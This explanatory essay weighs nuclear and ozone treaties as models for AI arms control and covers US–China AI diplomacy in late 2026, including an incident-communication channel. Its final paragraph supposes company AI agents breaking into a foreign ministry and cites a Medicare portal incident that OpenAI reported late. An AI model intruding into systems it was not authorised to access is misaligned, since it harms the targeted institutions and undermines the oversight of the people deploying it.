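The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual model for controlling AI. Most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the five recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology peacefully. IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium to check that nobody has diverted them. Nearly every country has joined, and far fewer have built nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s.

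Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few suppliers can make them and a large program needs many of them. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be copied electronically, and published research can make AI more powerful without any more chips. Ordinary companies also use the same chips for harmless work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to stop some members from pursuing weapons. Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Other countries had time to respond to both, but if superintelligence were as dangerous as MIRI thinks, even one violator's success could be disastrous. Many countries also resent the treaty because it lets only five powers keep nuclear weapons, and a halt to AI development that left today's leading companies ahead might cause similar resentment.

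The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked better. Governments agreed to reduce chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, before scientists had conclusively shown what caused the hole over Antarctica. They tightened the limits as the evidence improved, paid poorer countries to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined, and the parties have eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals.

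The Montreal Protocol's flexibility would suit AI, since a treaty could start by requiring tests and incident reports and add limits if models became more dangerous. Trade restrictions could also work, because countries that refused to join would still want chips. But manufacturers could replace ozone-destroying chemicals fairly cheaply, and no country expected those chemicals to make it more powerful than its rivals. Emissions of the chemicals can also be detected in the atmosphere, while a secret training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

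### Diplomacy in late 2026

Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI's dangers on 23 September 2026, according to AP. The briefing created no obligations. In the same chamber a year earlier, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump hasn't changed that policy. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

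Trump is more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", following Trump's name for all AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "in November 2026".

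On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This sounds more like an exchange between regulators than the start of an arms-control treaty, but any treaty would need some agreement on how to test a model.

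Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day of Trump's remarks. According to *Доналд Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump called for wider cooperation on AI, farm goods and energy. It is unclear whether this conversation was the exchange they had promised for November or whether officials held a separate one.

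New American limits on chip sales complicated the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed them among the threats to better relations. They would also complicate a treaty that relied on counting chips, because China would be showing inspectors how well the limits were working. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

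The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government might assume that American spies had sent them, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the US government can't explain an attack it doesn't know about, and no federal statute requires developers to report such a break-in to it. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.
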